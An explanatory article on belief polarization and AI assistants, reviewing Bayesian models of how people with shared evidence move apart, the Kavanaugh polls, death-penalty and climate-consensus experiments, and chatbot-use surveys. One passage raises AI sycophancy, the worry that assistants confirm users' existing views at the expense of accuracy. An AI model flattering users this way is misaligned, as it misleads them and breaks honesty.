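# Can AI assistants help users weigh politically charged evidence without deepening polarization?

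## What it means to weigh evidence and to polarize

Belief polarization happens when two people with opposed beliefs see the same evidence and each become surer of their own. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, and many have treated it as a plain failure of reasoning. It now matters in practice for AI assistants (general-purpose chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok), because people with opposed politics ask them what the evidence shows on vaccines, crime, climate or elections. An assistant selects evidence and explains what it means, so its answers could plausibly narrow or widen political disagreements.

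A Senate hearing from before the time of these assistants shows the problem well. On 27 September 2018 Christine Blasey Ford told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Brett Kavanaugh, President Trump's nominee to the US Supreme Court, had sexually assaulted her at a party in high school. Kavanaugh testified too, and denied it. A few days before the hearing, according to Marist Poll's *Kavanaugh Hearings, Sep 2018* (2018), 42% of Americans were unsure which of the two was telling the truth, 32% believed Ford and 26% believed Kavanaugh. A few days after it, Marist Poll's *Kavanaugh Hearings, Oct 2018* (2018) put the unsure at 22%, belief in Ford at 45% and belief in Kavanaugh at 33%. Wu (2018), in *NBC/PBC NewsHour/Marist polls on Kavanaugh’s confirmation*, breaks both polls down by party:

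| | Believe Ford | Believe Kavanaugh | Unsure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 32% → 45% | 26% → 33% | 42% → 22% |
| Democrats | 56% → 76% | 8% → 5% | 37% → 19% |
| Republicans | 5% → 8% | 59% → 76% | 36% → 17% |
| Independents | 32% → 47% | 24% → 29% | 44% → 23% |

The gap between the parties in belief in Ford grew from 51 points to 68. Bush (2018), in *More Americans believe Ford than Kavanaugh, according to new poll*, fairly described opinion as hardening along party lines. Few people seem to have switched sides, and the table shows that the large movement was from "unsure" to the side that most of one's party had already taken.

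Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, distinguish a shift from a moderate position to a more extreme one, which they regard as genuine polarization, from a shift out of neutrality into a moderate position, which they prefer to call "articulating a position". Nobody can distinguish the two in the Kavanaugh polls, because Marist asked people whom they believed but not how sure they were. It also interviewed a different sample each time (997 adults before the hearing, 1,183 after), so nobody can trace how an individual's view changed. The second sample had also had four days to hear commentary in addition to the testimony.

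Still, two camps watched the same hearing and ended up further apart. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) calls this a puzzle for philosophers who expect rational people with shared data to move toward agreement. How puzzling it is depends on how evidence ought to change a belief.

### Bayes' rule

The standard answer comes from probability theory. A person's *prior* is how probable that person holds a claim to be before seeing a piece of evidence, and the *posterior* is how probable afterwards. The *likelihood* is how probable the evidence would be if a given claim were true. Divide the likelihood of the evidence if the claim is true by its likelihood if the claim is false, and the result is the *likelihood ratio*. Bayes' rule ties these together, most simply in terms of odds (the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false):

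posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

or, writing H for the claim and D for the evidence,

P(H | D) / P(not-H | D) = [P(D | H) / P(D | not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)]

A ratio above 1 raises belief in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged.

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) give a medical example in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*. A patient has either Disease 1 or Disease 2, and a doctor thinks the probability of Disease 1 is 60%. A certain test result occurs in 90% of patients with Disease 1 and 10% of patients with Disease 2. The prior odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the posterior odds are 13.5, a probability of about 93%. If a colleague starts at 40% and reads the test the same way, the colleague's odds rise from 0.67 to 6, a probability of about 86%. The result narrows the gap between the doctors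 from 20 points to about 7, and the colleague, who had favored Disease 2, now also favors Disease 1.

People who expect evidence to settle arguments have this picture in mind. It depends on both doctors using the same likelihood ratio. If they do, one can't become more confident while the other becomes less confident, whatever their priors.

### The chess board

Two people can both follow Bayes' rule and still assign different likelihood ratios to the same evidence, though. Jern and colleagues illustrate this with an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Two spectators, Alice and Bob, both correctly see that white has the stronger position. Alice concludes that Smith is the better player because she thinks Smith is playing white, while Bob concludes that Jones is better because he thinks Smith is playing black.

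A belief about who plays white is a *background belief*, a belief that isn't about the disputed claim but changes what the evidence means for it. Suppose a strong position for white is three times as likely when the better player has white. Alice starts out 60% confident that Smith is better. Her likelihood ratio is 3, so her confidence rises to 82%. Bob starts at 40% with a ratio of 1/3, so his confidence drops to 18%. Seeing the same board has moved both of them from a mild lean to being fairly sure, in opposite directions.

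These two need someone to tell them who has the white pieces. A grandmaster who explained in detail why white is winning would push them further apart. With ratios of 9 and 1/9, they would end at 93% and 7%. In politics the background belief is usually harder to look up. It may concern the honesty of researchers, a newspaper's habits, or, in the Kavanaugh case, how likely a nominee's opponents would be to arrange a false accusation. Two viewers could agree on every word and gesture in the testimony and still disagree about how likely that is.

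### The death-penalty experiment

An experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, came to stand for the irrationality of political belief. It tested how people with strong opinions respond to mixed evidence. Guess and Coppock (2020) describe the design in detail. The experimenters surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and picked 48 with firm and consistent views, 24 in favor and 24 against. Each student read about two made-up studies of whether the death penalty deters murder, one finding that it does and the other that it doesn't.

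The students took the studies one at a time. They first got a card with only the study's result and rated how much it had changed their views, on a scale from −8 to 8. They then got a second card with the study's method and some criticisms of it. They rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, wrote an essay explaining their answers, and rated their change of view again. In Guess and Coppock's version, which they modeled on the original, one study compares ten pairs of neighboring states and reports more murders in the death-penalty state in eight of them. Critics object that ten other pairs might have shown the reverse.

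Each camp found the study that agreed with it more convincing. Supporters of the death penalty gave the pro-deterrence study an average of 1.4 for how convincing it was and the other study −1.8, while opponents gave them −2.1 and 0.1 respectively. By the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favor of capital punishment, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it. After seeing only the bare results, each camp had reported moving a little in the direction the study pointed, even when that was away from their own view. Once they had the methods and criticisms, which gave them more to object to, opponents reported a shift against the death penalty from reading the study in its favor, and supporters reported a shift toward it from reading the study against it.

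Under the simple form of Bayes' rule, this polarization looks like an error. Two studies of similar quality with opposite results should cancel, because a likelihood ratio of 3 times a likelihood ratio of 1/3 is 1, and nobody's view should change. If one study was better, both camps should have moved in the same direction. Instead, each camp seemed to accept the welcome result at face value, look for flaws in the other, and then count the outcome as fresh support. Lee Ross, one of the experimenters, wrote with Craig Anderson in 1982 that polarization was "in contrast to any normative strategy imaginable" for taking in new evidence. Jern and colleagues quote this verdict to dispute it, arguing that certain background beliefs about biased researchers could produce the same pattern without any error of reasoning.

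It is also unclear whether the students polarized at all. Lord and colleagues relied on the students' own reports of how they had changed. When Guess and Coppock ran the same procedure on 118 people online in 2014, the self-reports showed the same pattern, with larger effects. But they report that no replication comparing people's positions before and after has found polarization. The original study also had no control group that read a different mix of studies. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people different amounts of evidence for and against, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence they got. Kuhn and Lao's conclusion that polarization after mixed evidence is real but infrequent seems about right. The finding that people rate evidence by whether it suits them replicates very well, but it doesn't show that they become more extreme.

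### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

"Less polarized" can mean several things. People's beliefs can become more accurate. The gap between their beliefs or choices can shrink, which is what *convergence* means here. (Jern and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for two people who move toward each other from opposite directions.) Opposing camps can also come to dislike and distrust each other less, which is a fall in *affective polarization*. One of these changes often happens without the others.

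People can become more accurate without converging. Suppose a claim is true, and one person gives it a 10% chance while another gives it 1%. Both see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 and update on it correctly. The first moves to 50% and the second to about 8%. Both are now closer to the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 9 percentage points to 42. Neither polarized in the strict sense, since both moved in the same direction, but a researcher who measured only the gap would count this as a failure.

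An assistant could also bring a progressive and a conservative into complete agreement on a falsehood by giving both the same wrong murder rate. The death-penalty experiments have a milder form of this problem, because participants who moved "toward the evidence" were moving toward numbers that a psychologist had invented.

Affective polarization, or dislike of the other party, can also rise while people's beliefs become more accurate and closer together. Suppose two neighbors both come to accept, correctly, that crime in their city fell last year. One of them had heard the opposite from the other party's politicians for months and now thinks of those politicians as liars.

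Even when people agree on a fact, they may disagree about what to do. Before the 2018 hearing, Marist Poll asked Americans whether the Senate should confirm Kavanaugh if the charge against him were true. Overall, 59% said the Senate should reject him, but 54% of Republicans said it should still confirm him.

### How many people ask

Only a minority of people use AI assistants for politics, at least in the United States. About half of American adults use chatbots at all, up from a third in 2024 (Pew Research Center, *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, 2026). In an October survey of 5,273 adults, 8% said they used them for information about the midterms (Van Green, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, 2026). Of that group, 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate (*Pew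 finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). Those who wanted suggestions make up about 3% of all adults.

Reported chatbot use is higher when surveys ask broader questions. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March poll of 1,000 adults, 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, leaving many who sometimes do. About 8% use them to gather material for winning an argument. The share of Americans who use them for news rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026, according to AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026).

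People on the far left and far right are more likely than the average person to use chatbots for news. Worldwide, 10% of people do so each week, compared with 16% on the far left and 15% on the far right, according to Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). A third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a source is.

People disagree about what users gain from discussing political evidence with an AI assistant. Some argue that much political disagreement rests on false beliefs, which an assistant with the relevant facts and endless patience can correct. Others worry that assistants tend to confirm whatever users already assume, so that users on opposing sides each become more confident. Researchers call the tendency to agree at the expense of accuracy or completeness *sycophancy*. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on behavior,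 described the worry in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026): "So you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world." A third view is that an assistant should present the best case for each side and let the user weigh them.

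## How two rational people can move apart on the same evidence

The two chess spectators read the board in the same way, but their beliefs still moved apart because they disagreed about who had the white pieces. Jern and colleagues built on that example to give a general account of when two people who follow Bayes' rule can update in opposite directions. The answer would be trivial if the two could disagree about anything, so the account requires them to agree on what influences what and on how probable the evidence would be in every possible situation. They may differ only in how probable they think each situation is to begin with.

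### When the evidence depends only on the claim

Suppose that the evidence D depends on the claim H and on nothing else. Then both people have the same likelihood ratio and, like the two doctors, must move in the same direction. There is a short proof. Two people, A and B, move in opposite directions when

[P_A(H | D) − P_A(H)] × [P_B(H | D) − P_B(H)] < 0

because one bracket is then positive and the other negative. Jern, Chang and Kemp, in *Bayesian Belief Polarization* (2009), showed that for a claim with only two possible answers this comes down to a condition on the likelihoods:

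[P_A(D | H) − P_A(D | not-H)] × [P_B(D | H) − P_B(D | not-H)] < 0

If A and B agree on the likelihoods, both brackets contain the same number, so the product is a square and cannot be negative.

If D depends only on H, the same evidence also can't make a believer less sure of H and a skeptic more sure of it. Yet many people regard that as the sensible response to mixed evidence, and the psychologist Jonathan Baron wrote in a textbook that such evidence should normally move beliefs toward the middle of the range. Only a richer model can bring the two together from opposite sides, and Jern and colleagues found that the richer models that allow this also allow polarization.

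### Two families of networks

The richer models are *Bayesian networks*, diagrams with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences, plus a table of probabilities for each variable. They add a third variable, V, to H and D to represent a background belief. If V has some link to the others and nothing depends on D, there are seven ways to draw the arrows. Family 1 consists of four of these networks and the plain network in which H alone influences D. Family 2 consists of the other three.

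In Family 1, every route from the starting facts to the evidence passes through H. Suppose a woman expects the death penalty to deter murder because she thinks criminals weigh the consequences, and her brother doubts it because he thinks they act on impulse. If they agree that murder statistics depend only on whether the penalty deters, their views of criminals affect their priors but not how they should interpret the statistics, so they have to move in the same direction.

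In Family 2, at least one route reaches the evidence without passing through the claim, H. In the chess game, for example, the position on the board depends both on who is the better player and on who has white. In a second network, V influences both the claim and the evidence, but the claim doesn't directly influence the evidence. The third network is the same except that the claim also influences the evidence. All three can produce polarization, but don't always.

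The proof for Family 1 holds for networks of any size. It requires only that the two people assign the same probability to D given each value of H. Jern and colleagues conjecture that every other network in which the evidence bears on the claim can move people in opposite directions under some set of probabilities.

### The death-penalty model, worked through

For the death-penalty experiment, Jern and colleagues imagine two readers, again called Alice and Bob. H is the claim that the death penalty deters murder, and V is the claim that expert consensus supports deterrence. Alice thinks H is 80% likely and V 20%, while Bob thinks H is 20% likely and V 80%. Each therefore expects most experts to disagree with them.

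They also both suspect that researchers tend to find what they already believe. A study reaches the right answer 90% of the time when the experts are right, because the truth and the researchers' bias favor the same answer, but only 50% of the time when the experts are wrong, because the two favor opposite answers. The last column of the table gives the probability of one study finding against deterrence followed by one finding in favor.

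| Does the penalty deter (H)? | Do experts think it does (V)? | A study favors deterrence | One study each way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| No | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Yes | No | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |

Alice and Bob agree on every number in this table. To get a likelihood for H itself, each has to average over V, and they weight the rows differently. For Alice:

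P(one each way | H) = 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.218

P(one each way | not-H) = 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.122

Her likelihood ratio is 0.218/0.122, or about 1.79. Her prior odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, so her posterior odds are about 7.15, which is a probability of 87.7%. Bob's weights are the reverse of hers:

P(one each way | H) = 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.122

P(one each way | not-H) = 0.2 × 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.218

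His ratio is about 0.56, so his odds fall from 0.25 to 0.14 and his confidence in deterrence drops from 20% to 12.3%. The gap between them grows from 60 points to about 75.

The table shows why. Conflicting results are much more likely when the experts are wrong (0.25) than when they are right (0.09), so the pair of studies is evidence that the experts are wrong. Alice and Bob agree on this, and both go from 68% to about 86% sure that the experts are mistaken. They disagree only about what the experts believe.

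Both Alice and Bob take unwelcome results into account. If Alice reads the study against deterrence first, her confidence falls from 80% to 67%, while Bob's falls from 20% to 7%. The study in favor then raises Alice's to 88% and Bob's to 12%. Each study alone moves them in the same direction, and they end up further apart only after reading both. Two studies against deterrence would lower Alice's confidence to 54%. In 2009, Jern and colleagues contrasted this kind of reader with a gambler who grows surer that a roulette wheel favors red whether the next spin gives red, black or green. No set of background beliefs can make the gambler's reasoning consistent with Bayes' rule.

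This step-by-step pattern mostly matches what Lord and colleagues recorded in 1979, with one exception. Among the students who read the pro-deterrence study first, supporters of the death penalty grew slightly more confident after then reading the study against it. The model predicts that the second study would make them slightly less confident. Jern and colleagues point out that the 1979 paper did not report how much the answers varied, so it is hard to tell whether the mismatch is more than noise.

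### A second explanation, without distrust

The same experiment fits another network, in which nobody distrusts the researchers. V is the strength of the deterrent effect, on a scale from 1 (very weak) to 4 (very strong), and "the death penalty deters" means that V is 3 or 4. Alice gives levels 1 to 4 probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and Bob gives them 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. A study reports the true level 70% of the time and each wrong level 10% of the time.

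Now one study reports a very weak effect and another a very strong one. This pair of results has a probability of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 if the true level is 1 or 4, and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if it is 2 or 3. Weighting these by Alice's initial probabilities gives 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.07 = 0.044 for the levels that count as deterrence, and 0.1 × 0.07 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.008 for the other two. Her confidence in deterrence rises from 80% to 85%, and Bob's falls from 20% to 15%. At most one study can be right, and each reader treats the result they initially thought less likely as a fluke.

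The 2009 paper uses the same numbers to describe an election with two Republican and two Democratic candidates, where one poll puts a Republican ahead and another puts a Democrat ahead. Alice and Bob agree on how accurate the polls are, yet each becomes more confident that their favored party will win. So not every case of rational polarization is a dispute about trust.

Different background beliefs produce much the same pattern, and Lord and colleagues didn't ask their students what they thought of researchers or how strong an effect they expected, so we can't tell which explanation, if either, is correct. Jern and colleagues write, "We do not claim that either account is the correct explanation". They claim only that nobody can rule these accounts out in advance, so the experiment doesn't prove that the students were irrational, though it doesn't prove they were rational either. "Rational"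 here means only that people combine their beliefs with the evidence correctly, whether or not they had good reason to hold those beliefs.

### How often it could happen

To test whether these examples depend on carefully chosen numbers, Jern and colleagues filled the three networks of Family 2 with random probabilities, gave two simulated people different random priors, and let both update on the same evidence. They ran 20,000 trials for each setup. In 4.8% to 11.7% of trials, depending on the network and how they drew the probabilities, the person who started with the stronger belief in the claim became more confident in it, and the other person became less confident.

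This shows that the effect doesn't depend on an unusual choice of numbers. But the simulation counted any change larger than 0.00001, a thousandth of a percentage point, and it included pairs who leaned the same way at the start and then drifted apart. In their 2009 paper, Jern and colleagues also proved that in random networks of this kind, two people move toward each other from opposite directions exactly as often as they move apart. Real disputes aren't random draws, so to find out how often they produce the effect, someone would have to collect many everyday disagreements and work out the network behind each. Jern and colleagues suggest this but didn't attempt it.

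### Do people reason this way?

They did test whether people respond to background beliefs as the theory requires, using a medical puzzle in which nobody had a political stake. They told 417 people recruited online about a patient with one of four diseases. The diseases fell into two classes, and only the class mattered for treatment. A chart showing how common each disease had been among earlier patients made one class more likely overall. Participants judged which class the patient's disease belonged to and rated how sure they were, then did both again after seeing two conflicting test results.

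The three groups saw different test results. In the polarization group, one test pointed to the most common disease in the more likely class, and the other to a rare disease in the less likely class. A careful reader should dismiss the second test as a probable error and become more confident in the more likely class. In the moderation group, one test pointed to the less common disease in the more likely class, and the other to the more common disease in the less likely class, which should make a careful reader less confident. In the control group, the tests named opposite classes but no diseases, and should have cancelled out.

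People in the polarization and moderation groups moved in the predicted directions more often than the control group did. About one in five people in the control group became more certain. In the polarization group, 43% of those who also had to say which test was more likely to be accurate became more certain. But the most common response among those who weren't asked that extra question was to become less certain (40%), the opposite of what the model prescribes. The moderation group fit the model better, with 63% becoming less certain if they were asked the extra question and 52% if they weren't. Jern and colleagues call this qualified support and acknowledge that many individual responses didn't fit.

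Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (2025), repeated the experiment with 314 Americans and measured how much their confidence changed. In the polarization group, 45% became more certain, compared with 31% of the control group. An ideal reasoner would have gone from 65% to 83% confidence, but on average this group hardly moved, and its difference from the control group was too small to distinguish from zero. The moderation group became much less certain. A second study with 1,206 people, some of whom read that one of the answers would raise their taxes, found the same asymmetry.

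In the model that best fit these answers, people keep only about two possibilities in mind at a time, so they are slow to realize that a test result is probably a fluke. If this holds outside the laboratory, the mechanism that drives Alice and Bob apart is real but weaker in people than in the mathematics, and limited attention may sometimes make people polarize less than they rationally should.

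### Climate change and the 97% figure

The death-penalty model needs mixed evidence, but a single clear message can also push people apart. Jern and colleagues show this with a model of a 1975 experiment in which C. Daniel Batson gave people a story about church leaders covering up evidence that Jesus was not the son of God. Believers became more sure of Christianity and skeptics became less sure of it. In the model, V is a Christian or a secular worldview. A Christian worldview includes the expectation that others will attack the faith, so an attack is what believers would expect to see if they were right. With the paper's numbers, a believer's degree of belief rises from 82% to 87% and a skeptic's falls from 18% to 14%.

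Cook and Lewandowsky (2016), in *Rational Irrationality*, applied this idea to the political dispute over climate change and, unlike Jern and colleagues, estimated the probabilities from data. In 2013 they surveyed 325 Americans and 400 Australians. Only some participants saw a short text and graphic explaining that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. All participants reported how much they supported free markets, how much they trusted climate scientists, how many of those scientists they thought agreed, and whether they accepted human-caused warming.

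Their network has four variables. Support for free markets, which stands in for political worldview, influences acceptance of human-caused warming (H) and trust in climate scientists (T). H and T together influence whether a person would expect to see a scientific consensus (E).

Participants who saw the message estimated the level of scientific agreement at 91% on average, compared with 57% among those who hadn't seen it. In Australia, the message also raised acceptance of human-caused warming most among strong supporters of free markets, which narrowed the political gap. In the United States, strong free-market supporters who saw the message accepted human-caused warming less than similar people who didn't, and trusted climate scientists less. The abstract reports that this group's estimate of the consensus also fell, but the results section reports that it rose about equally among Americans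 of all views. If the results section is right, these people learned that more scientists agreed than they had thought, yet became less accepting of human-caused warming.

The fitted networks suggest how this can happen. Cook and Lewandowsky emphasize the probability of a consensus if warming is *not* human-caused and scientists are *not* trustworthy, which was 0.84 for the Americans and 0.48 for the Australians. Cook and Lewandowsky interpret the American figure as an expectation that scientists would manufacture agreement or fall into groupthink.

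That figure alone doesn't explain why a consensus would lower someone's belief in warming. People who expected scientists to agree whether or not warming is real would have no reason to change their belief. The consensus counts against warming only if they think it is less likely if warming is real than if it isn't. In the American network, someone who distrusts scientists gives a consensus a probability of only 0.04 if warming is real, so the likelihood ratio is 0.04/0.84, or about 1 to 19 against warming. In the Australian network, the corresponding figures are 0.94 and 0.48, so the consensus counts about 2 to 1 in favor of warming, even for someone who distrusts scientists.

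For a person at the very top of the free-market scale, averaged over trust and distrust, acceptance of human-caused warming falls from 18% to 8% in the American network and rises from 5% to 16% in the Australian one. The Australian figure is an extrapolation, because hardly anyone in that sample scored that high. The American 0.04 is probably unreliable too, because few people accept human-caused warming while distrusting climate scientists.

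There are other reasons not to rely on the American result. The effects were small. On a standard measure of effect size, the consensus message scored 0.011 for acceptance of warming, compared with 0.262 for free-market support. The two countries differed in how worldview changed the message's effect on acceptance, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Cook and Lewandowsky compared people who saw the message with others who didn't, so they didn't observe anyone changing their mind. They also leave it as an "open question" whether it is rational to expect a manufactured consensus.

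Later studies haven't generally found the same polarization. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, a study of 714 Americans, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) tested a consensus message shown before a misleading news article. The message didn't polarize acceptance of climate change, although strong free-market supporters again lost trust in climate scientists. The researchers acknowledged that the lack of polarization conflicted with the 2016 result.

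In the largest test, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 10,527 people and concluded that consensus messages don't polarize. People on the right and people with low trust in climate scientists corrected their estimate of the consensus more than others did, probably because their initial estimates were further off. Belief in climate change itself rose only slightly, by about a tenth of a standard deviation at most. So the American free-market supporters of 2013 are best seen as an example of how active distrust can change people's response to a message, and as a poor guide to how most people respond.

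### What an accurate summary leaves open

Someone summarizing the deterrence research for Alice and Bob might correctly tell them that two equally good studies found opposite results, but this is the same evidence that moved them apart. A more thorough summary can move them further apart. If it covers ten studies, split five and five, Alice ends at 94% and Bob at 6%. The gap between them has grown from 60 points to 88, even though both have read the same fair and complete account.

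The summary is silent on V, the question of what experts believe, and that is where Alice and Bob actually differ. Suppose it also cites a survey showing that most experts doubt deterrence, and both readers accept the survey. Now they have the same likelihood ratio. The ten studies take Alice to 99.8% and Bob to 97.6%, and the disagreement is practically over. (It ends, strangely, with both of them sure that the experts are wrong, because this model treats an even split as the mark of mistaken experts. Nobody should take that part as advice.)

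In the climate case, the background belief is about whether the experts are honest and competent, and a summary can't settle that by repeating the experts' findings. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, asked 2,545 Americans to imagine different levels of agreement among climate scientists, from 50% to 99%. As the level rose, average belief in human-caused warming rose among both Democrats and Republicans. People also came to see the scientists who agreed as both more skilled and more biased. When the imagined agreement went from 97% to 99%, 54% of people lowered their belief in human-caused warming. Some of these drops are probably noise in how people use a 100-point scale, but the result fits the idea that near-unanimity can look suspicious.

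Evidence about the scientists helped somewhat. One group first read a paragraph on the long history and foundations of climate science, which raised their belief in human-caused warming by about 2.4 points out of 100, beyond the effect of the consensus figure. Another group read about the institutional checks that limit bias in the field. They saw the scientists as slightly more skilled but about as biased as before.

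## What Bayesian models leave unexplained about polarization

Rational people can move apart after reading one survey or two studies. Why they would stay apart is harder to explain, because two well-known theorems predict that rational people who keep learning together, or keep comparing opinions, will end up agreeing. If political camps still disagree, either people aren't following Bayes' rule or politics doesn't meet the theorems' conditions.

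### What the agreement theorems require

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the first theorem in 1962. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, by Nielsen and Stewart, sets out its conditions. Two people with different priors learn the same accumulating evidence, which is complete, meaning that it eventually settles every question they have beliefs about. Neither may give a probability of zero to something the other considers possible. Each should then be certain (assign probability 1) that the largest gap between their beliefs, across all questions, will shrink toward zero.

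Political evidence is rarely complete. If the studies on deterrence were evenly split, for example, Alice and Bob would stay far apart however many they read, because the studies would never settle what the experts believe.

The condition about what is possible can also fail. Someone who gives zero probability to climate scientists being honest will never revise that probability. Nielsen and Stewart prove that under a weaker version of this condition, a rational person should be certain only that the two people will either reach consensus or polarize.

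The theorem also describes the limit of endless learning, but people form their political views on much less evidence. Before that limit, shared evidence can even create a disagreement. Suppose one person thinks a bill has a 10% chance of passing and another thinks it has a 90% chance. Before tossing a fair coin, both give a 50% chance to the claim that the coin and bill will "match" (heads and it passes, or tails and it fails). After the coin lands heads, the first person gives the claim 10% and the second gives it 90%, though neither has made a mistake. This example adds a bill to one from Nielsen and Stewart.

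*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for a claim are common knowledge, then those posteriors must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. *Common knowledge* means that each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Their common knowledge leaves open a set of possibilities. The first person's posterior is the same number, q₁, wherever in that set the truth lies, so the claim's probability over the whole set is q₁ under the first person's prior. By the same reasoning, it is q₂ under the second person's prior. They share a prior, so q₁ = q₂.

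Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Both people start out thinking every bias is equally likely. One tosses the coin once, gets heads, and gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. The other tosses it once, gets tails, and says 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, one exchange may not be enough, but they can keep trading revised numbers until they agree.

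Both of Aumann's conditions look doubtful in politics. Alice and Bob don't share a prior, and telling each other their posteriors makes those posteriors common knowledge only if they trust each other. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that rational people should assign different probabilities only when they have different information. Aumann acknowledged that the theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily". But he didn't think this disagreement was conclusive evidence, because such people may suspect each other of biased reasoning. The psychologist Amos Tversky suggested to him that people may also disregard information they find unpleasant.

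### Why camps agree on many issues at once

The failure of these conditions explains how disagreement can last, but not why someone's opinion on one political issue is often a good guide to their opinion on the next. In principle, each voter could hold a different mixture of views.

*Rational factionalization for agents with probabilistically related beliefs* (Freeborn, 2024) shows how this can happen when beliefs are linked. Everyone in the model agrees on how the beliefs are connected and receives identical evidence, but people start with different, randomly drawn degrees of belief. In one example, they have views on whether the air pressure is low and whether a barometer gives correct readings, and the two views are unrelated at first. As evidence accumulates that the barometer reads "low", people who trust it grow surer that the pressure is low, people who think it gives wrong readings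 grow surer that it isn't, and people with firm views about the pressure change their minds about the barometer. The simulated population of 40 ends up in two clusters, one that believes the pressure is low and the barometer is good, and one that believes neither. Adding beliefs about what type of barometer it is, and whether that type is reliable, produces four clusters.

Scientific institutions could play the same role as the barometer in disputes over vaccines and climate change. People who trust these institutions would come to accept their reports on both subjects, and people who distrust them would come to reject those reports.

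Freeborn also proves that rational people who receive the same evidence should expect either general convergence or factions, never scattering in all directions. Their beliefs on individual questions may grow further apart. But they should expect their whole sets of beliefs, including how likely they think each combination of answers is, to move closer together, because they have all learned the same thing. In the barometer example, both clusters now agree that low pressure with a bad barometer is unlikely. The proof concerns what people should expect before seeing the evidence, so an unexpected piece of evidence could still scatter them.

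Danenberg (2026), in *Bayesian Polarization*, asks which public evidence can push two people apart on every issue at once. His simplest example has two issues, economic policy and immigration, each with one right policy, either liberal or conservative. A liberal and a conservative then learn that the right policies are either both liberal or both conservative, but not which.

| Right policies | Liberal, before | Liberal, after | Conservative, before | Conservative, after |
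| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liberal on both | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conservative on both | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 |

On each issue, the liberal's confidence in the liberal policy rises from 62.5% to 75%, and the conservative's falls from 37.5% to 25%. With two issues and two options on each, this is the only kind of evidence that can keep people polarized on both in the long run. With more options, the evidence must meet three conditions. It must leave both extremes possible on each issue while ruling out some combinations that contain extremes. It must not clearly favor one side overall. And it must not reveal a trade-off, in which a conservative answer on one issue always comes with a liberal answer on the other.

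The table also shows a limit. Both people have doubled their confidence that the conservative policies are right on both issues, and both have doubled it for the liberal policies. They moved apart on each issue but in the same direction on the combinations. Danenberg proves that Bayesian updating rules out some stronger forms of polarization:

| Where the two move apart | After one piece of evidence | In the long run |
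| --- | --- | --- |
| On each issue separately | Possible | Possible |
| Also on whether conservatives are right about several issues together | Possible | Impossible |
| Also on every weaker combination, such as "right about at least one" | Impossible | Impossible |

It is harder to say what evidence would teach people that the right answers go together. Danenberg suggests that people learn that some combinations of views are inconsistent, such as Marxist economics with strictly traditional social views. Some may be, but a voter who learns which positions parties bundle together learns little about which policies work. Some bundles also have no obvious logic. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) points out that Americans who dismiss climate science also tend to think that widespread gun ownership carries few risks and that legal marijuana would carry unacceptable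 ones. A libertarian outlook might explain the first two beliefs, but it doesn't fit the third.

### When trust depends on agreement

Weatherall and O'Connor explain such bundles without assuming any link between the subjects. Their model extends an earlier one about a single question, which they developed with scientists in mind in *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall 2017). For example, doctors might be choosing between two pills. They know that pill A works half the time and that pill B is either slightly better or slightly worse. B is in fact better, but they don't know that. Each doctor prescribes whichever pill seems better, sees how many patients recover, shares the results with everyone, and updates by Bayes' rule. In simulations the doctors always reach consensus, though sometimes on the wrong pill, because once they all favor A, nobody tests B any more.

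O'Connor and Weatherall then make one change to the model, so that doctors treat a colleague's results as less certain the further that colleague's beliefs are from their own. The group can now split into lasting camps, even though everyone wants the truth and sees all the data. Doctors who favor A produce no new evidence about B, and they discount the evidence from B's supporters. The group's beliefs also become less accurate.

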